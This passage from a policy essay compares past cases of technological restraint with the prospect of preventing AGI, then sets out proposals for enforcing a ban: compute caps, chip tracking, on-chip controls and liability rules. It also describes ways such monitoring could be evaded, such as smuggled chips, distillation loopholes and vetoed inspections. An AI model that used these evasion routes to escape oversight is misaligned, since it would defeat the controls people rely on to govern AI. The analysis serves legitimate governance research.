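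The two-month estimate is doubtful. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but also reports that preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. If researchers had started in January 2020, when the genome of the virus was first published, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. To save time, they would have had to cut the preparations short. AI Impacts considers a drastic version, in which volunteers meet someone who has Covid, and guesses that it could have saved six months. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes another study, which estimates a saving of one to eight months.

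The ethics boards that review medical research were the main obstacle. Congress created the American boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board is blamed if it approves a trial that kills someone but gets hardly any credit if a trial saves thousands of lives, so it has good reason to be cautious. Other countries have similar committees, so drug companies could not easily avoid review by moving the trial abroad. AI Impacts thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions from an earlier launch. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing quickly. He considers the uncertainty about who could have profited the best reason to doubt all three of Heninger's cases.

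Doctors never gave up challenge trials in general. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 different pathogens. For Covid, caution delayed a trial by about a year at most.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses.

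No one is known to have broken the pause. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the people asking them to stop were the leaders of the field. These leaders were also asking them only to wait until they had agreed on precautions, and meant to resume as soon as they had.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and a few would be postponed. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them as years passed without an accident.

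The full pause therefore lasted about seven months and set science back very little. Commercial pressure soon followed. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976 and had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. In 1977 a San Francisco team also working on insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it for use. The scientists destroyed the results, but their haste suggests that a pause would have been harder to arrange by then.

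### Cloning and editing human embryos

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and many people expected a cloned human to follow. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, the use of cloning to make a baby. The UN General Assembly also condemned human cloning in a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although its Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop it. A religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and almost thirty years after Dolly, no cloned baby has been confirmed.

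People gave up little by not cloning themselves. Infertile couples usually have other ways to have children, and cloning is inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many failed pregnancies and probably some very sick children, all for the few people who wanted a clone. Scientists continued the useful part of the research, and by 2013 they could make cloned human embryos as a source of stem cells.

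Editing an embryo's genes has wider appeal because it could spare a child and all its descendants an inherited disease. By 2020, at least 70 countries prohibited doctors from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from even considering applications to do so.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that, despite opposition to the practice, he had edited the genes of twin girls born that year to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He had needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and forged ethics papers. His university dismissed him, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The punishment may have deterred others, as there has been no confirmed case since.

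Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering it in 2025. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then founded Origin Genomics, which describes itself as "solely focused on research".

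Tie told NPR that she hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, 2026). Her company tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by affected families. One donor, Nicole Ezra, has an inherited condition that often leads to bowel cancer, and she and her husband have also invested in the company.

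Most couples like the Ezras can already screen their embryos and implant a healthy one instead of editing them. A child of someone with Ezra's condition has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so if a couple has four embryos, the chance that all of them carry it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. But some couples get very few embryos. The Ezras had only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Editing could be very valuable to such couples, and demand would be far larger if it could also make children taller or cleverer. Alta Charo, an expert on law and bioethics, told NPR that she worries about clinics opening in countries with looser rules. If even one country allowed such clinics, the worldwide restraint could end.

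### Mirror bacteria

The proteins and DNA in all known living things are "handed", like a glove that fits only one hand. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of single molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

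In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms. They estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. Several of them had regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds when they analysed the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror life but wanted research on single mirror molecules to continue. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that their call would lapse if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be unusually dangerous.

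In July 2026, the United States stopped federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* points to a footnote that includes creating mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. But a funding rule does not forbid private companies from doing the work with their own money. The Chinese site Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

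RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) sets out an American strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. It argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing the harm won't work, because the knowledge needed to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Deciding where to stop research is difficult because there is no established way to tell which experiments on mirror molecules bring scientists dangerously close to creating a mirror organism, as RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes.

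Of all the civilian cases, this one most resembles an attempt to prevent AGI, because scientists want to stop even the first organism from being built and began trying years in advance. So far they have given up little by holding back. They can keep the valuable molecules, no company has billions at stake in the organism, and nobody could build one today. Holding back will be much harder once a well-equipped laboratory could build one in a year.

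### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Several countries banned them in most spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest by 2010.

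The US government estimated that the original cuts in CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion, while the benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. People gave up little because they could keep their refrigerators. Substitutes were not ready for every use in 1987, but the prospect of a ban gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. DuPont, the biggest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it stood to profit from selling the replacements.

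Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the agreement. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and they restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, so a country outside the agreement would lose much of its market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay for the change. Every country in the UN had joined by 2009.

Some people evaded the controls on CFCs. In the 1990s smugglers brought them into the United States, often by labelling new material as recycled. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the main types, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although official production had stopped. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase, or slightly more, to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make cheap insulating foam. China cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had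 fallen back. The extra emissions were roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, less than 5% of the 1980s peak. A few years of emissions at that level did not prevent the ozone layer from slowly recovering.

### Controls that people evaded

Rulers in early modern Europe wanted the benefits of printing without the books they disliked. Francis I of France went further in January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Catholic mass. He forbade all printing on pain of hanging, but backed down within weeks. In England, a 1586 decree confined printing to London and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and required official approval for new books.

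People evaded such controls by printing abroad or in secret. William Tyndale had his English New Testament printed in Germany in the 1520s, and merchants smuggled copies into England among their cloth. In 1588 and 1589 a group of Puritans carted a press from house to house to print pamphlets mocking the bishops. The authorities seized the press after less than a year, but the pamphlets had already spread. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. The Ottoman Empire is a doubtful example of more successful control. Historians have found no text of the ban on printing that some writers say the sultans imposed from 1485 until the 1720s, and Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by 1493.

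Britain tried to hold back the use of textile machinery in other countries while its own factories went on using it. Parliament banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774, and it was already illegal to recruit skilled workers to go abroad. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, another English mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

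The ban may have delayed Britain's rivals by some years. Slater's machines started running 19 years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill in England, though the American War of Independence took up part of that time. By the 1820s foreign workshops were making machines of their own, and British manufacturers complained that the law only protected their competitors. Parliament let skilled workers leave in 1824 and lifted the ban on machinery in 1843.

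American controls on encryption in the 1990s failed faster. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the US government classed strong versions as munitions. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, but companies could generally export only weak encryption with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in January 1997 a student in California found one in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2^88 times as long.

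In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a strong encryption program, PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules on exporting software did not apply to printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. Programmers in other countries were also writing strong encryption. The government lifted most of the export controls in 2000.

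The controls had some effect while they lasted, because many foreigners used the weak encryption that came with their American web browser. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

| Technology | Result by late 2026 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric geoengineering | Delayed, with restraint weakening | About 50 years without large-scale use |
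| Nuclear power in Italy | Abandoned | 36 years |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Abandoned | 3 years since the last closure |
| New reactors in the United States | Regulated until few were worth building | Since the late 1970s |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Delayed | About a year at most |
| Recombinant DNA | Delayed, then regulated | 7-month pause, rules since 1976 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Abandoned, with no confirmed case | 29 years since Dolly |
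| Babies from edited embryos | Banned in many countries, evaded in 2018 | No confirmed case since He's |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet possible, US federal funding stopped | 2 years since the warning |
| CFCs | Abandoned, with some evasion | 30 years in rich countries, 16 elsewhere |
| Unlicensed printing in England | Evaded | 109 years, with a gap in the 1640s |
| British cotton machinery exports | Evaded | 69 years |
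| Strong encryption exports from the US | Evaded | About 9 years after PGP |

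## What distinguishes restraint that lasted, and whether AGI fits

The number of technologies people have given up is unreliable evidence about AGI, because the record omits some cases of restraint and includes others that weren't restraint at all.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need closer study. He suspects there are many more. The atomic bomb is well known, but a weapon that officials rejected at the planning stage may be recorded only in a footnote or a closed archive. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argued that people who do come across such a case often explain it away by assuming that the technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

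The opposite error comes from how people look for cases of restraint. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading about restraint. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the tempting technologies that people built anyway. Its list of plausible cases it has not investigated includes airships, although passengers left those for faster aeroplanes.

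Suppose people had 100 chances to build something they wanted and could build, and turned down 20 of them. If half of those refusals left no trace, a historian would find 10 refusals among 90 technologies, or 11%. If the historian also mistook 15 failed ideas for refusals, the count would rise to 25 in 105, or 24%. Nobody knows the real size of either error. The cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest what helped, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

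### The dispute over early electric cars

Even a well-documented case can be hard to classify. In 1900, petrol cars made up only about a fifth of American production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest. Within about ten years, petrol cars dominated. Maas includes electric cars among his candidate cases of restraint and attributes their decline to culture, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.

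An older explanation is that electric cars were worse. The Electric Vehicle Company planned to run 12,000 electric cabs but put only about 2,000 into service. A Richmond Fed history quotes a description of the cabs as clumsy and expensive, with batteries that weighed a ton and needed replacing after every trip. The company defaulted in 1907.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models and blamed the electricity grid instead. As they explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, electric cars cost more than petrol cars but were not overpriced for their performance, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. But drivers outside the cities had nowhere to charge them, and by the time the grid reached the countryside, manufacturers had committed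 to petrol. LSE's *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021) reports that if the grid had developed 20 years earlier, electric cars might have taken 68% to 79% of the market. That estimate comes from a simulation, and Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely alternative was a mixed system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars elsewhere.

None of these accounts involves restraint, since people who bought petrol cars preferred them. The case is better evidence that early choices can keep a workable technology marginal for most of a century. Even then, electric cars came back, and in 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids.

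### Substitutes and quick advantages

Sceptics can accept all the genuine cases of restraint and still deny that they apply to AGI. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, say it is easy to constrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Countries could turn down nuclear power because they had coal, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They argue that human cloning is not a counterexample, because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

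The rule that restraint lasts when people have a good substitute fits most of the record. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use bullets, and most couples who can't edit an embryo can screen several embryos instead. People abroad had no equally good substitute for British textile machinery or strong encryption, and both were smuggled or copied.

Covid-19 challenge trials fit the rule less well. If they would have brought vaccines forward, the gain would have been enormous and almost immediate, and nothing else would have saved the same months. A defender of the rule can answer that the public would have gained much more than the drug companies, but governments also held back, even though they had strong reasons to want the pandemic over.

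Restraint can also produce substitutes, so a government that wants to give up a technology doesn't always have to wait for a replacement. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol increased research on replacements for CFCs. A working-paper version compared these replacements with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to the ozone layer. Relative to that group, patents rose by 400% after the agreement and scientific articles by 500%. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the treaty led to about four in five of the later patents on CFC substitutes. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments and investors funded long before it could compete with coal.

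A refrigerator works just as well with a different coolant, but a substitute for AGI is much harder to think of. AGI's main attraction is that it could do nearly any mental work without a person, and anything else that could do that would also be AGI. Drago wants developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose to full automation, because a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They are probably right about cost, but voters may mostly want particular things from AGI, such as new medicines. Better tools could supply some of those, which would make AGI easier to refuse, though still hard.

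### Making the sceptics' rule testable

Drago mainly objects that the rule is unfalsifiable. If people build a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, it can't have mattered much. He also notes that the rule is narrower than another claim in the Mechanize essay, that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right.

The complaint is partly fair. The argument about cloning doesn't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have known in advance that a clone would take about twenty years to grow up. But Barnett and colleagues never say how large or how quick an advantage has to be, so they could reclassify any case that didn't fit afterwards.

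To test the rule, researchers would have to choose a measure of advantage before looking at the outcomes. They could use the adopter's yearly gain over the best substitute, as a share of its income, and the number of years before the gain arrives. They would take both numbers from estimates made before anyone knew whether the technology would be built. They would also need a list of technologies that wasn't compiled with restraint in mind, such as the one the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, of a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The rule might predict, for example, that no ban lasts twenty years if the gain exceeds 5% of income and arrives within five years. Several bans that lasted that long under those conditions would refute it.

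Nobody seems to have run such a test. AI Impacts' estimates, which it made after the fact, at least give a rough idea of the size of the temptations in its three cases. The last column divides them by national income at roughly the relevant time:

| What people held back from | Estimated money forgone | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | €1.8 billion a year | 0.1% |
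| More nuclear power in the United States, replacing coal | $16 billion a year | 0.06% |
| Geoengineering by one large country | about $10 billion a year | 0.04%, if the country is the United States |
| Covid-19 challenge trials in the United States | $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion, once | 4% to 8% of one year's income |

Apart from the challenge trials, whose benefit is doubtful, people turned down about a thousandth of national income or less. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which two of Mechanize's founders wrote before they started the company, considers the possibility that AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude. Few if any earlier technologies could have raised output even tenfold, it adds, so there is hardly any record of attempts to regulate one. If AGI is anywhere near that valuable, past successes and failures of restraint are both weak evidence about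 whether people could refuse it, because they involved much smaller gains. The 2023 paper was suitably cautious. It found no compelling reason to be confident that regulation would hold back AI's economic effects for several decades, which is a much weaker claim than that full automation is inevitable.

A fair measure of a technology's advantage would also subtract the danger to the country adopting it. Nuclear power and vaccine trials never threatened to destroy the country that used them. A government that expected to lose control of AGI might judge AGI's net advantage to be negative, however much money it could make, and then the sceptics' rule wouldn't apply.

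### Money and time

Maas and AI Impacts have both suggested conditions that make restraint easier, and AGI fits the economic ones poorly. Maas thinks restraint is easier when a technology needs a long programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way. The nuclear-powered aircraft was like this, because a reactor too heavy to fly was of little use. AI developers can sell the models they make on the way to AGI, so they don't need customers or investors who believe in AGI.

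In 2023, Korzekwa's AI Impacts essay, now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, over 130 times what Stardust has raised for geoengineering. Alibaba's plan for superintelligence is more than five times the size of Microsoft's investment. Korzekwa also expected AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could.

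AGI would probably bring benefits quickly too. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) The owner of a newly trained AGI could therefore use the same chips to run thousands of copies at once, whereas a cloned baby would take years to grow up.

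### Who could build it, and with what

The physical side of AI is much more favourable to restraint. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for special memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a country cut off from this supply could not simply find its own, as the Soviet Union did with uranium. Top researchers are also scarce. Drago reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly raised the offer by $500 million.

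This scarcity means fewer actors would have to agree. Roussel and colleagues think it justifies a model with only two players, the United States and China, and Peter Barnett hopes that each could bring its allies into an agreement. But AGI does not meet another of Maas's conditions, that a single institution owns the technology. President Kennedy could end the nuclear aircraft programme because his government was paying for it. An American or Chinese leader who wanted to stop AGI would have to stop several companies that are spending other people's money, and would need new laws or a willingness to use existing ones aggressively.

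Large AI data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between a missile silo, which is large, fixed and has an obvious purpose, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre falls between the two. It needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, but the same chips can serve ordinary customers, scientists or an army. Korzekwa worried that officials might not be able to tell whether a data centre was training an AI or updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is unmistakable.

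These advantages are also temporary. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, 100 chips would be enough after about 6.3 years, and at the fast rate, after about 1.7 years. A ban would have to slow this progress a great deal to keep chips a useful bottleneck for a generation. The scarcity of researchers could end even sooner if AI systems learn to do the research.

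### Opinion, accidents and other countries

Polls show public support for restraint, but people who want proof of safety may not care enough to change their vote. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, ran that poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos survey corroborates it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Yet many people who want proof of safety now use AI every day, whereas Italians who rejected nuclear power didn't have to give up anything they were using at home.

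Korzekwa thinks norms work when they make breaking the rules look villainous. A drug company that defied its regulators and infected volunteers might not survive the scandal. Building AGI, by contrast, still brings a researcher money and prestige. He also doubts that scientists could create a taboo as they did with geoengineering, because geoengineering was a tiny field and many people have already built careers in AI.

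Accidents can change opinion quickly. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, although it is hard to know how much these events caused the opposition and how much they just illustrate its arguments. Their effect is also unpredictable. Korzekwa notes that Chernobyl was a strong argument for better-designed reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument for having none. Roussel and colleagues mention growing reports of AI systems behaving unpredictably, but no AI accident has yet affected opinion as Chernobyl did. To do so, an accident would have to be frightening enough to change policy but small enough for people to recover from.

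One country's decision matters most when others follow it. National bans on CFCs in spray cans came before a worldwide treaty, but Italy's rejection of nuclear power made no difference to France. No country with a leading AI company has banned AGI, so nobody knows whether such a ban would spread. It would also have to spread further than most bans. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a policy that stops half of them does about half as much good as stopping them all. But if a single AGI could endanger everyone, stopping all but one developer might do very little good.

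| Condition that helps restraint | Past example | AGI in late 2026 | Can policy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | Other coolants instead of CFCs | Weak, since AI tools replace only part of it | Partly, by paying for better tools |
| Slow payoff | Human cloning | Absent, since copies could start work at once | Hardly |
| No profit along the way | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Absent, since developers sell every generation | Partly, by restricting what they can sell |
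| Few capable actors | Early recombinant DNA research | Present, mainly the United States and China | Yes, but only while inputs are scarce |
| Visible facilities | Large nuclear tests | Partly, since data centres are visible but their purpose isn't | Partly, through inspection and chip monitoring |
| Scarce inputs | Missing for the atomic bomb, since uranium was too common | Present, but weakening every year | Policy can prolong it but probably not restore it |
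| Single owner | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Absent | Yes, if governments took control |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power in Italy | Mixed | Partly |
| Warning accidents | Chernobyl | Minor so far | No, but policy can require companies to report them |
| National decisions that spread | Bans on CFC spray cans | Untested | Yes |

### What policy can change, and in what order

The rows of the table are not equally important. The prospect of profit gives people a reason to build AGI, and scarce chips make it possible to stop them, so a change in either could outweigh several of the other conditions. The conditions that most clearly favour restraint are the ones disappearing.

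Peter Barnett sorts the developments that could make restraint impossible by how easily governments could reverse them. He counts company influence and a refusal to accept inspections among the reversible ones. He thinks it would be difficult to track down chips that have spread around the world, or to end a society's dependence on AI. He considers it almost impossible to undo progress in training methods or the release of a dangerous model. Governments can't make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model. A government that wants to keep the option of preventing AGI should therefore make keeping chips scarce its first priority, even if it has no current plans to use that option.

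Profits are harder to deal with, but laws could reduce them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* suggests that governments could forbid the use of AI for certain kinds of work, or interpret copyright so broadly that companies couldn't make much money from models trained on other people's data. Either measure would weaken the incentive to build the next model, but it would also be unpopular with customers, and more so as more people came to rely on AI.

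Governments could also change who makes the decision. An AI regulator with the power to refuse licences could be as cautious as a medical review board if it, too, took more blame for disasters than for lost benefits. But it would have to license training as well as sales because, as AI Impacts notes, developers may be able to make progress towards dangerous AI with little deployment.

All of these measures take time, and nobody knows how much there is. Peter Barnett finds no clear point of no return, because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many or know what a model can do before training it. He works for an organisation that wants AI development halted, but the uncertainty is just as much a problem for a government that would rather wait and see. By the time it was convinced that AGI was too dangerous to build, it might no longer be able to stop anyone from building it.

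## How a ban on AGI would be enforced and how it could fail

Most proposals for preventing AGI would regulate computer chips, because governments can track chips far more easily than software or ideas. A program costs almost nothing to copy and can be sent abroad in seconds. AI chips are expensive and very hard to make, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply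 chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. They can, however, calculate in advance how many arithmetic operations the training will take. Aguirre calls this number a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

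The most detailed plan for a ban is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty's stated target is superintelligence, but it would halt development before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

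The first part of the draft limits training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

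The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. People could keep using the older, larger models. Many of these are public and cannot be recalled, so the draft limits further training of them.

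The second part would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters above this limit would have to move into shared facilities.

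Governments would look for the biggest clusters first, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with technicians. The timetable roughly matches how quickly each size of cluster could break the rules:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
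| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, although the timetable allows two years for the smallest. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, and these won't appear in ordinary sales records.

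Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre to keep them from disappearing. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

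Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work the owner had declared. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre restricted to slow cables could still serve customers, but large training runs would be impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

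The draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training, training across many separate sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other powerful states might join later. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort, giving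 both all the monitoring data, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Vetoing an inspection would also look very suspicious, but it would still keep inspectors from the evidence.

A country that broke the rules or refused to join would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed and there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. That rule would probably be unenforceable against the United States or China.

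### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

Aguirre's plan would cap training at 10^27 operations, which is 1,000 times MIRI's limit and which 100,000 H100s could reach in about four months. He would also limit how fast a system runs to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the maximum output of that many H100s. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

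Aguirre's way of counting compute closes a loophole. A developer can use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, which then appears to have taken little compute to train. Aguirre would count the training of both. If the large model took 8 × 10^26 operations and the small one 3 × 10^26, the small one's total would be 1.1 × 10^27, which is over the cap.

He relies more than MIRI does on controls inside the chips. A chip could be designed to stop working unless an authorised body kept renewing its licence, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. Timing its reply to a signed message could also show roughly where it is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the sender.

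Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation probably won't prevent AGI unless it is quite low. He intends his cap mainly to stop superintelligence and relies on liability law and regulation for AGI. Anyone who built a system that was highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had taken every precaution. Victims could claim full damages from any of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, including criminal penalties in the worst cases. A system that clearly lacked one of the three properties would fall under ordinary liability rules. Regulators would also have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained an AGI, and courts could halt dangerous projects.

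A country can introduce liability without waiting for a treaty. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, while its shareholders would have kept all the profits if things had gone well. The threat of prison might deter its executives more, unless they believed their system was safe. A liability law in one country also does little to stop a developer in another.

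MIRI's plan would keep AGI illegal everywhere, but it would require extensive monitoring. Aguirre's plan might allow a company to build AGI if it stayed under the cap and persuaded regulators that its system was safe.

### Whether inspectors could tell

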